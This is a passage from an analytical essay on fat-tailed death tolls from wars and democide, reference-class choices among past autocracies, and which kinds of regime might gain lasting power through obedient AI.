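The fitting has several steps. Small conflicts often follow a different pattern from large ones, so the researcher first picks a threshold and ignores everything below it. With n events above the threshold m, the standard estimate is

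α = 1 + n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the death tolls and ln is the natural logarithm. The researcher repeats this for different thresholds and keeps the one where the curve fits best. Finally, a computer generates many artificial data sets from the fitted curve. If the artificial sets usually fit the curve about as badly as the real data do, the power law is a plausible description.

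The logarithms prevent the largest event from dominating the estimate. In an invented example, five wars kill 10,000, 20,000, 50,000, 200,000 and 10 million people, and the threshold is 10,000 deaths. The exponent is about 1.4 and the average death toll is about 2.1 million. Without the largest war, the exponent rises to about 1.75, while the average drops to 70,000. This is why *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends the exponent as a much steadier guide to the danger than the average of past events.

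The next table gives the consequences of different exponents for events above the threshold.

| Exponent α | At least 10 times the threshold | At least 100 times the threshold | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 | 30% | 9% | infinite |
| 1.67 | 21% | 5% | infinite |
| 2.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 3 times the threshold |
| 3.5 | 0.3% | 0.001% | 1.7 times the threshold |

When the exponent α is 2 or less, the average is infinite. If α is 1.53, the largest war in a sample is typically about 77 times as big as the largest in a sample with a tenth as many wars, so the average keeps rising however many wars there are. The average for real wars behaves the same way until death tolls approach the size of the world's population.

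Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, applied this method to the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Their tolls ranged from 1,000 battle deaths to 16.6 million in the Second World War. The 51 wars above a threshold of 7,061 battle deaths followed a power law with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. The real wars fitted the curve better than 78% of the artificial data sets did, so there is no sign that the power law is wrong. Under the fitted curve, about 0.8 of the 51 wars would be expected to be as large as the Second World War, and there was one.

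Other data give similar exponents. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, found values of 1.54, 1.63 and 1.64 in three conflict databases. One of these begins in 1946 and another in 1989, so the world wars are not the only reason the tail is heavy.

Cirillo and Taleb, whose data go back two thousand years, described the tail with a shape parameter, ξ, instead of an exponent. The average is infinite if ξ is 1 or more, and the corresponding exponent for large events is 1 + 1/ξ. Using the 331 events in their data with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at about 1.5, or an exponent of about 1.67. That is close to the other estimates, even though their data include civil wars, famine deaths in some sieges, and repression under Stalin and Mao.

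To get a finite average, they used a formula that stretches the scale of deaths so that a toll equal to the world population, 7.2 billion, becomes infinite. Tolls like those on record hardly change (70 million becomes about 70.3 million), but 3.6 billion becomes 5 billion and 7.1 billion becomes about 31 billion. They fitted a curve to the stretched tolls and then converted it back to the original scale, so that no toll in the tail exceeds the world population.

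### Heavy tails without cruel rulers

Death tolls can have a heavy tail even without a few monstrous rulers, because of the way harm spreads once it has started or how many people happen to be in its path. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti found almost the same exponents for natural disasters, including 1.51 for deaths in earthquakes and 1.65 for deaths in storms.

Wars may work in a similar way. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports power-law exponents of about 1.5 to 1.7 for casualties in whole wars and about 2.5 for casualties in the individual attacks within a war. With these exponents, the average size of an attack is finite, while the average size of a war behaves as if it were infinite. In a simulation that built wars by adding up attacks drawn from distributions with exponents around 2.5, the wars had exponents in the observed range,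 so some wars could be extremely deadly without any single attack being so.

The power laws therefore can't show how much rulers' characters vary. They do show that the total harm from a type of event can depend on a few cases, whatever the cause. A regime that kills at a moderate rate for decades might end up as far out in the tail as one that kills enormous numbers in a few years. Lasting control of obedient AI would give a regime a very long time over which its killings could accumulate.

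### Whether the tail has become thinner

People might dismiss the worst regimes as relics of the first half of the twentieth century. There has been no world war since 1945, and political scientists who talk of a "long peace" think something has changed. Clauset defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars. Ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003.

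He then tested whether luck could explain the difference. He kept the real starting dates of all 95 wars but repeatedly assigned each one a death toll drawn at random from the historical list. Of these simulated histories, 62% contained a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars. So a peace like the current one is ordinary even if the danger never changes. If large wars continue at their present rate, the peace would have to last about another hundred years before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the underlying risk is constant, the probability of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century is about 43%.

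Clauset acknowledges that 95 wars are too few to rule out anything but a dramatic change. But the small sample also weakens claims that the danger has declined. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came an average of 93 years apart, with gaps that varied widely, so a few decades without one are weak evidence of a decline.

The answer also depends on how one counts the dead. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) uses data on wars from 1816 to 2007 to estimate the probability that they became less severe after some turning point. With raw death tolls, the probability began to rise only after the Second World War and never went above 0.37. With tolls adjusted to a common scale, it was above 0.66 for a broad range of war sizes. Clauset objects to the usual adjustment, which divides by population, because it assumes that doubling Canada's population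 would make a war in Yemen more violent. The world's population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always makes violence seem to decline.

Whatever the trend, a large war could now spread much further than it once did. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a modern war could affect everyone. Distance therefore no longer protects most people from any particular tyrant.

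### How far to trust the death tolls

Historians disagree about many of the tolls, sometimes by a factor of several. One estimate for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million deaths, but Cirillo and Taleb suggest that the real number could be a tenth of that. The population in tax records dropped sharply after the rebellion, but that may be because fewer tax collectors were left to count people.

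To see how much this matters, they refitted the curve using a random toll for each conflict, drawn from between its lowest and highest estimates. The estimated shape hardly changed.

Deaths in the essay's more recent list would also remain concentrated in a few events if its tolls for the worst events were much too high. The essay describes its tolls as uncertain, especially the one for the Dungan Revolt, a nineteenth-century war in China. Halving the tolls of the ten worst events would change the average a lot, but those ten would still account for about 52% of the deaths.

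A bigger problem is what to count as one event. Historians use the name "Mongol invasions" for wars that took place over more than a century, and "Hundred Years' War" for a series of separate conflicts. Grouping wars this way sometimes turns several events into one huge one. Cirillo and Taleb considered breaking up anything longer than 25 years, but could find no good reason to choose 25 rather than 17. The essay, by contrast, splits the Second World War into three events. Counting it as one would make room for two more events among the ten worst and raise the ten's share of deaths above 68%.

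Regimes are more relevant than events to the comparison with misaligned AI. One regime can be responsible for several atrocities, as Nazi Germany was for the Holocaust and much of the war in Europe, and most regimes are responsible for none on this scale. The average of 2.3 million covers only events that killed more than 100,000 people, so it is not the toll of a typical autocracy. Adding up killings by regime might also make the tail heavier, as adding up attacks does for wars.

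The lists also combine deaths from wars between states, which make up a large part of the toll, with governments' killing of people under their own control. A regime with no rivals would have no other state to fight, so the second kind of killing is the closest precedent for what it might do. Clauset counts only battle deaths in wars between states, so his figure for the Second World War is 16.6 million, while Cirillo and Taleb use 73 million. He leaves out civil wars, which are about three times as common but have different causes and are usually smaller. None of these studies fits a curve to repression alone, so the idea that repression has the same tail is a guess.

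The essay also leaves out accidental famines and pandemics, on the grounds that intentional killing reveals what people want and so better predicts what they would do with more powerful technology. As technology improves, fewer people should die from accidents, and more of what happens will depend on the values of those in charge. This is a sensible choice for predicting a distant future, but it may leave out the important risk of indifferent rulers. A ruler who doesn't need workers could let people starve without wanting them dead, and a list of deliberate killings doesn't show how common such indifference is.

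Deaths are also an incomplete measure of harm. North Korea's government is responsible for a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, which would place it far down a list of the deadliest regimes. Yet nearly half of its 26 million people are malnourished, the state runs prison camps where guards torture people, and South Koreans are more than twenty times as wealthy. The essay treats the division of Korea as close to a natural experiment, though other differences between the two countries have also contributed to the gap.

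### Ideology or unequal power

Most of the disagreement about causes is over whether the worst atrocities came from rulers' beliefs or from their unchecked power. According to the essay, fanatical ideology was among the most important causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The exceptions were Leopold II's rule of the Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed, and the First World War, which it attributes mainly to rivalry between great powers. Clearly non-fanatical actors were responsible for 40 million deaths (16%), and fanatical ones for 174 million (69%). Totalitarian regimes caused about 138 million of those 174 million deaths.

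Fanatical beliefs and totalitarian rule overlap so much that it is hard to know which produced the other. The essay argues that the beliefs came first. Years before they took power, Hitler set out his racial theories and his support for violence in *Mein Kampf* (1925), and Lenin called for a bloody war of extermination (1906). People who believe that much of humanity is evil have a reason to build a state that denies all rights to those they consider evil.

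A reader of the essay was not convinced. He wrote that the Mongols conquered without much ideology, and that the European colonisers of the Americas, Australia and Africa would have won for purely material reasons. In his view, bad things happened because one side had far more power than the other, and they would often have happened whatever the ideology. He made an exception for atrocities such as Stalin's Great Purge, which he thought was too self-destructive to explain without ideology. He concluded that spreading power widely is better than looking for benevolent people to hold it, because anyone's values can change.

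Another writer defended the essay, replying that wars are more destructive when the two sides are evenly matched, because a much weaker side gives in or loses quickly. The United States had an extraordinary advantage over every other country from about 1990 to 2015, and that period was unusually peaceful. Genghis Khan may also have come to believe that the supreme god had chosen him to rule the world. The first reader found this last point weak because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions.

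The data alone can't settle the argument. The essay's list begins in 1800, so it leaves out the Mongols and most of the colonial conquests, which are the critic's best examples. It also leaves out the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800. Greed and unequal power explain the slave trades better than fanaticism does. Rulers are also judged to be fanatics in hindsight, a judgement the essay describes as uncertain in many cases.

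Obedient AI would give any regime that controlled it more power over its people than any past ruler has had. If unequal power is enough to cause atrocities, even a regime with no grand ideology would be dangerous, and we should give the worst outcomes more weight for every kind of autocracy. If fanaticism is also necessary, most of the danger comes from a few recognisable movements. The peaceful years after 1990 suggest that unequal power isn't enough, but the dominant country in that period was a democracy. Leopold's Congo is a closer match for an autocracy with obedient AI. Leopold had nearly complete control over millions of people, wanted mainly to get rich, and was responsible for one of the ten deadliest atrocities of the last two centuries.

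## Which past regimes count as evidence

Leopold's rule of the Congo is useful evidence only if an autocracy with obedient AI would resemble a colony run by a distant king. Such an autocracy might be more like the great powers of the twentieth century, or the one-party states of today. Mass killing has been far more common in some of these groups than in others, so how much weight someone gives the worst regimes depends on which past cases they treat as similar.

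### One case, many classes

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate a probability. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a fifty-year-old woman who climbs mountains and doesn't smoke will live to eighty. Non-smokers and mountaineers have different survival rates, so the estimate depends on which group the insurer uses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, because one case belongs to many classes and these can give different probabilities.

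People usually treat the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as the rate at which something happens in a class of similar cases. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects every account of probability that gives real guidance. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still has to decide which facts about the woman to base the belief on. Hájek thought that part of the problem disappears once people accept that every probability is conditional. "Her chance of reaching eighty" is then short for her chance given some description of her, and two different figures can both be correct because they are conditional on different descriptions. But he conceded that this doesn't settle which figure to act on.

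The two figures can't simply be combined. If 70% of non-smokers and 50% of mountaineers reach eighty, the rate among non-smoking mountaineers could be 30%, 60% or 80%. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that nothing follows from the two rates alone, and that the only remedy is to collect data on non-smoking mountaineers.

According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can efficiently reduce the errors of someone who makes many predictions at once, but they can't solve the reference class problem for a single case. An insurer can use these tools because it has many customers, whereas lasting autocratic control of AI would happen once at most.

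### Five classes of autocracy

Before counting autocracies, a researcher has to decide what counts as one. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. Iran has been autocratic for its whole independent history, but they count the Pahlavi monarchy (1925–1979) and the clerical state that replaced it as two regimes. When Ali Khamenei succeeded Ruhollah Khomeini, the regime stayed the same, because the rules about who could lead had not changed. By this definition, there were 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people.

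Their data set describes how regimes ended, but not how many people they killed. The political scientist R. J. Rummel counted what he called democide, the killing of people by governments outside battle. His *Death by Government* (1994) put the total for 1900 to 1987 at 169 million. Four regimes (the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China) accounted for 128 million of these deaths, or 76%. Fifteen regimes killed more than a million people each, although he considered some of these cases, such as North Korea and Mexico, only suspected. In *The Horde of Centi-Kilo Murderers*, he counted another 47 regimes that killed at least 100,000 people each, about 10.8 million in total.

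Neither source gives the share of autocracies that killed over a million people. The shares below come from matching Rummel's fifteen regimes to each class by hand, so they are rough. There is no standard list of great-power autocracies or totalitarian regimes, and other people would draw up slightly different ones.

| Class | Members | Killed over a million | Missing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic regimes, 1946–2010 | 280 | About 9 (3%) | Nazi Germany, imperial Japan, colonies, very small countries |
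| Autocratic great powers since 1900 | About 8 | 5 (63%) | Murderous regimes in weaker countries, such as Cambodia |
| Totalitarian regimes since 1900 | About 8 | 5 (63%) | Milder autocracies that may later become totalitarian |
| Autocracies at the end of 2025 | 92 | 3 (3%) | Every regime that has already fallen |
| Rulers who seized power themselves | No agreed list | No sourced figure | Heirs, committees and leaders who rose within a party |

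The nine regimes in the first row are the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nationalist China, Cambodia, Vietnam, Poland, Pakistan, Yugoslavia and North Korea. Several did much of their killing before 1946, and Nationalist China lost the mainland in 1949. The match also misses later atrocities, because most of Rummel's tables stop in 1987.

The great powers are Tsarist Russia, the Soviet Union, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany, Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan, fascist Italy and Communist China. Leaving out Tsarist Russia's doubtful toll reduces the share to 50%. Adding Nationalist China instead, which received a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, raises it to 67%.

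The list of totalitarian regimes is the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Communist China, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, North Korea, Albania, Burma under Ne Win and Iran since 1979. Many scholars would leave out Burma and Iran, which would raise the share to five out of six. Using this class as evidence is also partly circular, because historians are more likely to call a regime totalitarian if it killed huge numbers of its own people.

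The three present-day cases are China, Vietnam and North Korea. In all three, most of the deaths Rummel counted happened under earlier leaders, and probably none of today's autocrats has killed a million people outside battle. That is somewhat reassuring about the present rulers, but their rule is not over. The Nazi regime had also killed far fewer than a million people by 1935.

The last row matters most to anyone worried about coups, and it has the weakest evidence. Mao and Pol Pot won power by force and clearly belong in it. Hitler's 1923 coup failed. Germany's president later appointed him chancellor, and he destroyed the other parties only after that. Stalin rose through a party that had already taken over the state. It isn't obvious that Hitler and Stalin should count as having seized power, and the harm attributed to the class depends heavily on whether they do.

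### How solid the counts are

Some of the fifteen regimes are so close to the threshold that one decision about which deaths to count moves them across it. A summary of Rummel's figures on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, gives 1.1 million deaths for Russia between 1900 and 1917. About half a million of these were Kurds in Turkey whom Armenian irregulars from the Russian Empire killed during the First World War. Most of the others were prisoners of war. Blaming the irregulars rather than the tsar for the Kurdish deaths would reduce his regime's total to around 600,000.

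Mexico's entry covers 1900 to 1920 and combines Porfirio Díaz's dictatorship with the revolutionary governments and warlords that followed it. Geddes and colleagues would treat these as separate regimes, and perhaps none of them alone killed a million people.

The largest tolls are even less certain, but errors in them don't affect the shares in the table. On his website, *20th Century Democide*, Rummel later raised his figure for Communist China from 38.7 million to 76.7 million because he had decided to count the famine of 1958 to 1962 as killing by the government. He also raised his count of deaths under colonial rule from 870,000 to 50 million. His total for the century rose from 174 million to 262 million. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard 2022) gives a range of 80 to 200 million deaths in mass killings since 1900. China's toll exceeds one million under either of Rummel's figures,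 but using the higher one would nearly double its contribution to an average toll.

Colonial deaths are harder to classify. Several colonial powers were democracies at home, so a list of autocracies leaves out their empires, and Geddes and colleagues put countries that were not independent in a separate category. But people in a colony couldn't vote out their rulers, so colonies belong in the evidence if the relevant class is governments that their subjects could not remove. It is also reasonable to worry about a government that answers to its own citizens but uses obedient AI to rule millions of others, and the closest precedents for that are colonial.

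The threshold of a million deaths also tends to leave out regimes that ruled small countries. Albania's communist regime, which the blog's summary calls "ultra-totalitarian", killed about 100,000 people, a tenth of the number needed to appear in the table. But Albania had only about two million people for much of the period, so the regime killed roughly one in twenty. The Khmer Rouge killed more than 31% of Cambodia's population in less than four years. In a state of eight billion people, a million deaths would be one in 8,000. The share of the population killed may be a better guide to what a regime with worldwide control would do, and by that measure some of the worst regimes ran small countries.

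### Counting states, rulers, people or output

The share also depends on whether we count regimes or rulers. Geddes and colleagues found that about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime, so the average regime had a little more than two rulers, and the 280 regimes would have had roughly 600. If one ruler was responsible for the killing in each of the nine murderous regimes, the share falls from 3% of regimes to 1.5% of rulers.

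Whether to count rulers or regimes depends on who would make their rule permanent. If a single dictator tells his AI to pursue his goals forever, it makes sense to count rulers. If a party keeps control and goes on replacing its leaders, it makes more sense to count regimes, because the party would have many chances to choose a terrible leader. Mixing up the units causes large errors. Geddes and colleagues calculated that treating every change of leader as the end of a regime underestimates how stable autocracies are by about 50%, while counting only transitions to democracy as endings overestimates how long autocratic regimes survive by 100%.

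Another question is whether a large present-day state should count for more than a small one. The essay on ideological fanaticism lists Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. These three are about 3% of the world's 92 autocracies and have about 2% of the world's people, but only 0.5% of its economic output. Weighting regimes by economic output would therefore give fanatical ones much less influence than counting each state equally.

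The essay describes China's present government as a pragmatic technocracy that replaced Mao's fanaticism. The table compares the three states with a hypothetical group in which China has returned to something like Maoism. China has about 1.4 billion people and an economy of about $20 trillion.

| Measure | The three fanatical states | With a Maoist China added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of autocratic states | 3% | 4% |
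| Share of world population | 2% | About 19% |
| Share of world output | 0.5% | About 18% |

A change in one government would barely affect the count of states, but it would make the share of output more than thirty times as large. Weighting regimes by size therefore relies heavily on a judgement about one or two countries, and on that judgement staying true until somebody gains lasting control of AI. But counting states can be badly misleading too, since Mao's China in 1960 was one state among about a hundred and had more than a fifth of the world's people.

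States may be the wrong thing to count. The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, meet the essay's description of fanatics but aren't on its list because Yemen's recognised government is a different one. If AI allowed a small group to take over without already running a state, it might make more sense to count people. The essay estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, could be described as ideological fanatics. This estimate is very loose because it relies mostly on surveys, many ten to twenty years old, that asked people whether they approved of violence for a cause. Most people who say they approve will never hurt anyone, let alone be in a position to seize control of AI.

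### Narrow classes and broad ones

A broad class has the advantage of numbers. If a class has n members and a share p of them did something, the usual measure of uncertainty in that share, its standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For nine regimes out of 280, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the underlying rate is probably between 1% and 6%. For five great powers out of eight, it is 17 points, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 90%.

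These figures are too optimistic for both classes because the formula assumes that the cases are independent. The Soviet Union installed or supported the communist governments of Poland, North Korea and China, so 280 regimes provide fewer than 280 independent pieces of evidence. Among the great powers, Germany and Japan did most of their killing during the same world war.

But a narrow class is more likely to resemble the case in question. A country that wins a race to advanced AI would probably be large, rich and technically advanced. Most of the 280 regimes were nothing like that, so even a precise estimate of how often they killed a million people may not apply to such a country.

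Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing between the two. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Wesley Salmon preferred the broadest class that no relevant feature would split into parts with different rates. Under Salmon's rule, great powers should have their own class only if being a great power changes the chance of mass killing. It probably does, because a government with 200 million subjects has more people to kill and more capacity to invade its neighbours. But if great powers killed more people only for these reasons, their record is weak evidence that their rulers were crueller.

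Knutsen found that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies, and found no positive link between growth and stronger legislative limits on the ruler. Judged by average growth, that seems to justify separating one-party states from monarchies, but not autocracies with strong legislatures from those with weak ones. A feature can, however, affect the range of outcomes without changing the average. Jones and Olken found that individual autocrats had the strongest effects on growth where no parties or legislatures restrained them. When the worry is about extreme cases, a classification needs to separate regimes by how widely their outcomes vary as well as by their average performance.

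Narrowing the class until it fits perfectly leaves too few regimes to give a useful estimate. If it includes only great powers that are autocracies today, it contains just China and Russia. China's regime killed tens of millions of people under Mao, while Russia's current regime has killed far fewer than a million outside battle. The share of murderous regimes is then 50%, or zero if Mao's rule was too long ago to count.

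### The objection that no past ruler qualifies

If the class is narrowed one step further, to rulers with secure, AI-backed power, it is empty. No past ruler had obedient AI to replace his soldiers and workers and keep him in power indefinitely. The share of such rulers who committed atrocities is therefore undefined. Some people who are optimistic about a single ruler with obedient AI conclude that Stalin and Mao are very weak evidence of what such a ruler would do.

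As a point about method, this would rule out past evidence about any event, because every event has an empty reference class if it is described in enough detail. No one had landed on the Moon before 1969, but engineers could still estimate the risks from engine tests and from earlier flights that had gone part of the way. An empty class means that nobody can read the probability directly from a table, but the nearest cases can still be relevant.

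The objection also rules out evidence for optimism. If Stalin is irrelevant because he had no AI, so are the leaders of modern Vietnam, and the fairly comfortable lives of people in Hanoi are no reason to expect a tolerable future. Someone who rejects all historical evidence can't use it to value a typical autocracy at +30, and should be unsure about both ends of the range.

A better version of the objection is about why past rulers caused harm. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan, a region near Moscow, promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat production in a year. To meet the target, officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, which crippled later production, and the party chief killed himself. Honest and capable AI advisers would have told Khrushchev that the plan was impossible. A ruler who had such advisers, and who no longer needed his subjects' labour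 or his neighbours' land, would lack many of the reasons past rulers had for causing harm. Insecurity seems to be another. Geddes and colleagues cite several studies in which dictators who feared punishment after losing power were more likely to start wars.

But the checks on past rulers, such as their subordinates' refusals and their own deaths, would disappear along with the pressures. So, without an exact precedent, the historical record could lead us to overestimate the danger of a future autocrat if his harm would come mainly from need and error, or underestimate it if the harm would come mainly from what he wants.

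History offers a little evidence here, because past rulers differed in how secure they were. Stalin had defeated his main rivals by the end of the 1920s, yet he launched the Great Purge in the following decade. This counts against the idea that killing stops once a ruler has beaten his rivals. It isn't decisive, because an optimist could say that Stalin never felt safe, since he feared foreign invasion and saw plots everywhere. We can't learn from a count of regimes whether a ruler who truly was safe would become kinder, because that is a question about psychology.

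### Combining several classes

Someone who can't decide between two classes doesn't have to pick one. If a is the weight on the narrow class, the combined estimate is

p = a × p(narrow) + (1 − a) × p(broad)

Suppose the narrow class is great powers, at 63%, and the broad class is all autocracies since 1946, at 3%. A weight of 10% on the great powers gives a combined estimate of about 9%, and a weight of 50% gives about 33%. If no future can be worse than −100, the break-even weight is 23%, and the combined estimate reaches it when the weight on the great powers is about a third.

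The two percentages measure slightly different things. A regime that kills a million people isn't necessarily the worst kind, and Pakistan, which is in the broad class because of its army's killings in 1971, did not try to control nearly all of private life. If only half of the regimes above the threshold were bad enough for a value of −100, the weight on the great powers would have to be about three quarters. Still, the exercise shows how much the result depends on a number that most people never state.

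One way to choose a is to decide how many great powers the record of other autocracies should count as. With eight great powers, someone who treats that record as equivalent to sixteen would set a at 8/(8 + 16), or a third. Someone who thinks great powers are very different from other regimes would use a number smaller than sixteen, and so rely more on the eight. Easterly and Pennings similarly shrink a leader's growth record towards that of a typical leader when the record is short. They could estimate the right amount of shrinkage from hundreds of leaders, whereas there are only eight great powers to learn from. The choice of sixteen is a judgement, but people can argue about it openly.

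### Reasoning from motives

Another response is to ask what a ruler would want to do and what would stop him, instead of how often similar rulers did it. Eswaran (2021) built such a model in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*. In it, groups commit atrocities because they want territory, and a sense of "us" and "them" makes them more willing to do so because they care about their own side's welfare and not the other's. In data for 1800 to 2020, religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity.

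This kind of reasoning applies to new circumstances more easily than a frequency does. A ruler who already controlled everything would have no territory left to conquer, so that motive would fade, but he could still hate a religious minority. In a world of obedient AI, the estimated danger would therefore fall for rulers driven mainly by greed, such as Leopold in the Congo, but hardly at all for those driven by hatred, such as Hitler.

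An association in historical data doesn't prove that a motive caused the killing, and almost all of the data come from places where the killers also had something to gain. If hostility mostly makes people more willing to kill for land, it might do much less harm once land no longer mattered. Eswaran's results can't rule this out, because no group in the past two centuries has had everything it could want.

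The other weakness is that knowing a fanatical ruler would be terrible is only useful with some idea of how likely the ruler is to be a fanatic, and Hájek's point applies to that estimate too. About 3% of present autocracies have clearly fanatical governments, while most of the deadliest regimes of the twentieth century were clearly fanatical. The motives that would matter are those of the people in a position to control advanced AI, who are a different group again.

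## Which kind of regime would prevail

A race to control advanced AI would have only a few serious contestants, and they would not be a random sample of past rulers. Some would want to win more than others, and some would have better access to AI. The regime weights have to account for this and for the chance that the winner changes before its rule becomes permanent.

### Supposing that some autocracy wins

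Because the regime weights suppose that some autocracy has won, they are conditional probabilities:

weight of the worst kind = (chance that the worst kind gains lasting control) ÷ (chance that any autocracy does)

If the chance of permanent totalitarian rule is 1% and the chance of permanent autocracy of any kind is 10%, the conditional weight on totalitarian rule is 10%. Someone can therefore think permanent totalitarian rule very unlikely and still give it a large weight, if they think other kinds of permanent autocracy are unlikely too. Safeguards that halved both chances would make the world much safer but leave the weight at 10%. AI takeovers also come in different kinds, and each kind needs its own conditional weight.

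Caplan's guesses about totalitarianism depend heavily on how many independent countries remain. As 80,000 Hours reports, he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. The 25% comes closest to a regime weight, but it also covers a world government that starts out democratic. If the one remaining government were already an autocracy, the chance should be higher.

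It also matters how people define the worst regimes. Stephen Clare posted a version of his 80,000 Hours article on totalitarianism to the Effective Altruism Forum as *Stable totalitarianism*. A reader pointed out that its definition might not cover a state that gave some freedoms to millions of people while enslaving or torturing 95% of humanity. Such a state belongs among the worst regimes even if its own citizens live well.

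### Who tries to seize power, and who succeeds

People who attempt coups are probably more aggressive than most. Daniel Filan suggested this to Davidson in episode 46 of his AI safety podcast, AXRP (2025), and Davidson agreed. Psychologists have found signs that dark traits such as narcissism and Machiavellianism are unusually common among business, military and political leaders, perhaps because people with these traits are often obsessed with power and fame.

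The size of the effect depends on how much more often such people try, and how much more often they succeed:

odds among winners = odds among people in a position to seize power × relative rate of trying × relative rate of success

Suppose that 5% of the people who could seize power would run the worst kind of regime, which is odds of 5 to 95. If they try four times as often as the others and their attempts succeed twice as often, the odds become 40 to 95, and the chance that a successful takeover produces the worst kind of regime is about 30%. If they are one and a half times as likely to try and equally likely to succeed, the chance is only about 7%. The essay on ideological fanaticism leans towards the lower end, suggesting that fanatical and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. It puts more emphasis on how much worse their rule would be.

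History suggests that fanatics are good at taking power by force. Lenin, Mao and the clerics who have ruled Iran since 1979 all came to power through revolutions. Members of such movements may be willing to die for the cause and have few scruples about terror. They also trust one another, which helps with the central difficulty of any coup.

Davidson explained on AXRP how a tenth of an army can defeat the rest. The plotters storm the main buildings, threaten senior commanders into silence and broadcast claims that the army supports them. Most soldiers may prefer the old government, but they don't know that the others do too and it is dangerous to ask, so they go along with a new ruler few of them wanted.

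A second round of selection could happen between countries. Davidson thought that a democratic United States with the best AI would be unlikely to dominate everyone else completely. Powerful groups there value trade and foreign allies, and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down. A dictator could set foreign policy to suit himself and force the companies to charge extortionate prices. So even if coups are rare, a large share of the regimes that go on to control the world could have begun with one.

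New movements could also arise during the upheaval AI causes. Less than 25 years separated the founding of the Nazi party from the Holocaust, and the chaos of Germany's Weimar Republic helped Hitler rise. If AI caused mass unemployment and discredited existing institutions within a few years, a movement nobody has heard of today could be governing a major power when AI makes its rule permanent. Considering only today's fanatical states could therefore greatly understate the danger.

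Some kinds of autocracy also last longer than others, so they are more likely to be in power at the critical moment. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) analyzed all authoritarian regimes established since 1900 and found that those born in violent social revolution lasted nearly three times as long on average as the rest, with 71% surviving for thirty years or more. If such regimes were 10% of new autocracies and lasted three times as long, they would be 25% of the autocracies in power at any given time.

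Not every revolutionary regime is among the worst, and a regime that lasts longer has more time to become milder, as China's did. The researchers attributed revolutionary regimes' durability to strong ruling parties, the destruction of rival centres of power, protection against coups and greater capacity for repression. Obedient AI could give almost any ruler the last two, so revolutionary regimes might lose much of their advantage in durability.

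### What holds the worst regimes back

Dogma makes a state worse at science. The essay on ideological fanaticism blames the failure of the Nazi nuclear programme partly on the regime's rejection of relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". The Nazis also drove out Jewish scientists who later helped Germany's enemies. Even modern China, which is far less dogmatic, loses talent to freer countries. In 2022 figures, more than 70% of Chinese students who earn doctorates in science and engineering in the United States stay there.

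Dogma also leads to poor strategy. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and brought a reluctant United States into the war. The Islamic State wasted resources defending Dabiq, an unimportant Syrian town, because a prophecy named it as the site of the final battle.

Fanatical regimes can partly protect themselves from their own dogma. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket because both let engineers think clearly about weapons, even when free thought was dangerous elsewhere. Such regimes can also steal technology they can't invent. A state with good hackers might copy the weights of an AI model (the numbers that store what it has learned) without having the scientists to train one. However, AI could put a fanatical regime further behind its rivals if it insisted that its AI systems share its false beliefs and its rivals made no such demand of theirs.

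Intolerant regimes have a harder time finding allies. Communists, religious fundamentalists and nationalists tend to see one another as enemies, and moderates as weak or corrupt. Other states have good reason to doubt a fanatic's promises and believe his threats. Hitler, for example, invaded the Soviet Union after almost two years as Stalin's partner. Still, the war did great harm to everyone involved, and democracies have sometimes helped one fanatical state against another, as they helped Stalin against Hitler.

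The most fanatical states are also far from the frontier of AI. Liberal democracies produce roughly 75% of the world's output, while Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan produce almost none. According to the essay, it is next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up. If advanced AI arrives soon, they will have too little time, and if it arrives late, the damage done by dogma will have had longer to build up.

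A leader of the United States or China could still become fanatical, or a fanatic could take over either country. Such a ruler would control its laboratories, data centres and engineers, and he might secure his rule before his dogma damaged them. Most of the risk of the worst kind of regime therefore probably comes from a leading country falling under fanatical rule, rather than from the rise of today's most fanatical states.

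### When position matters more than cruelty

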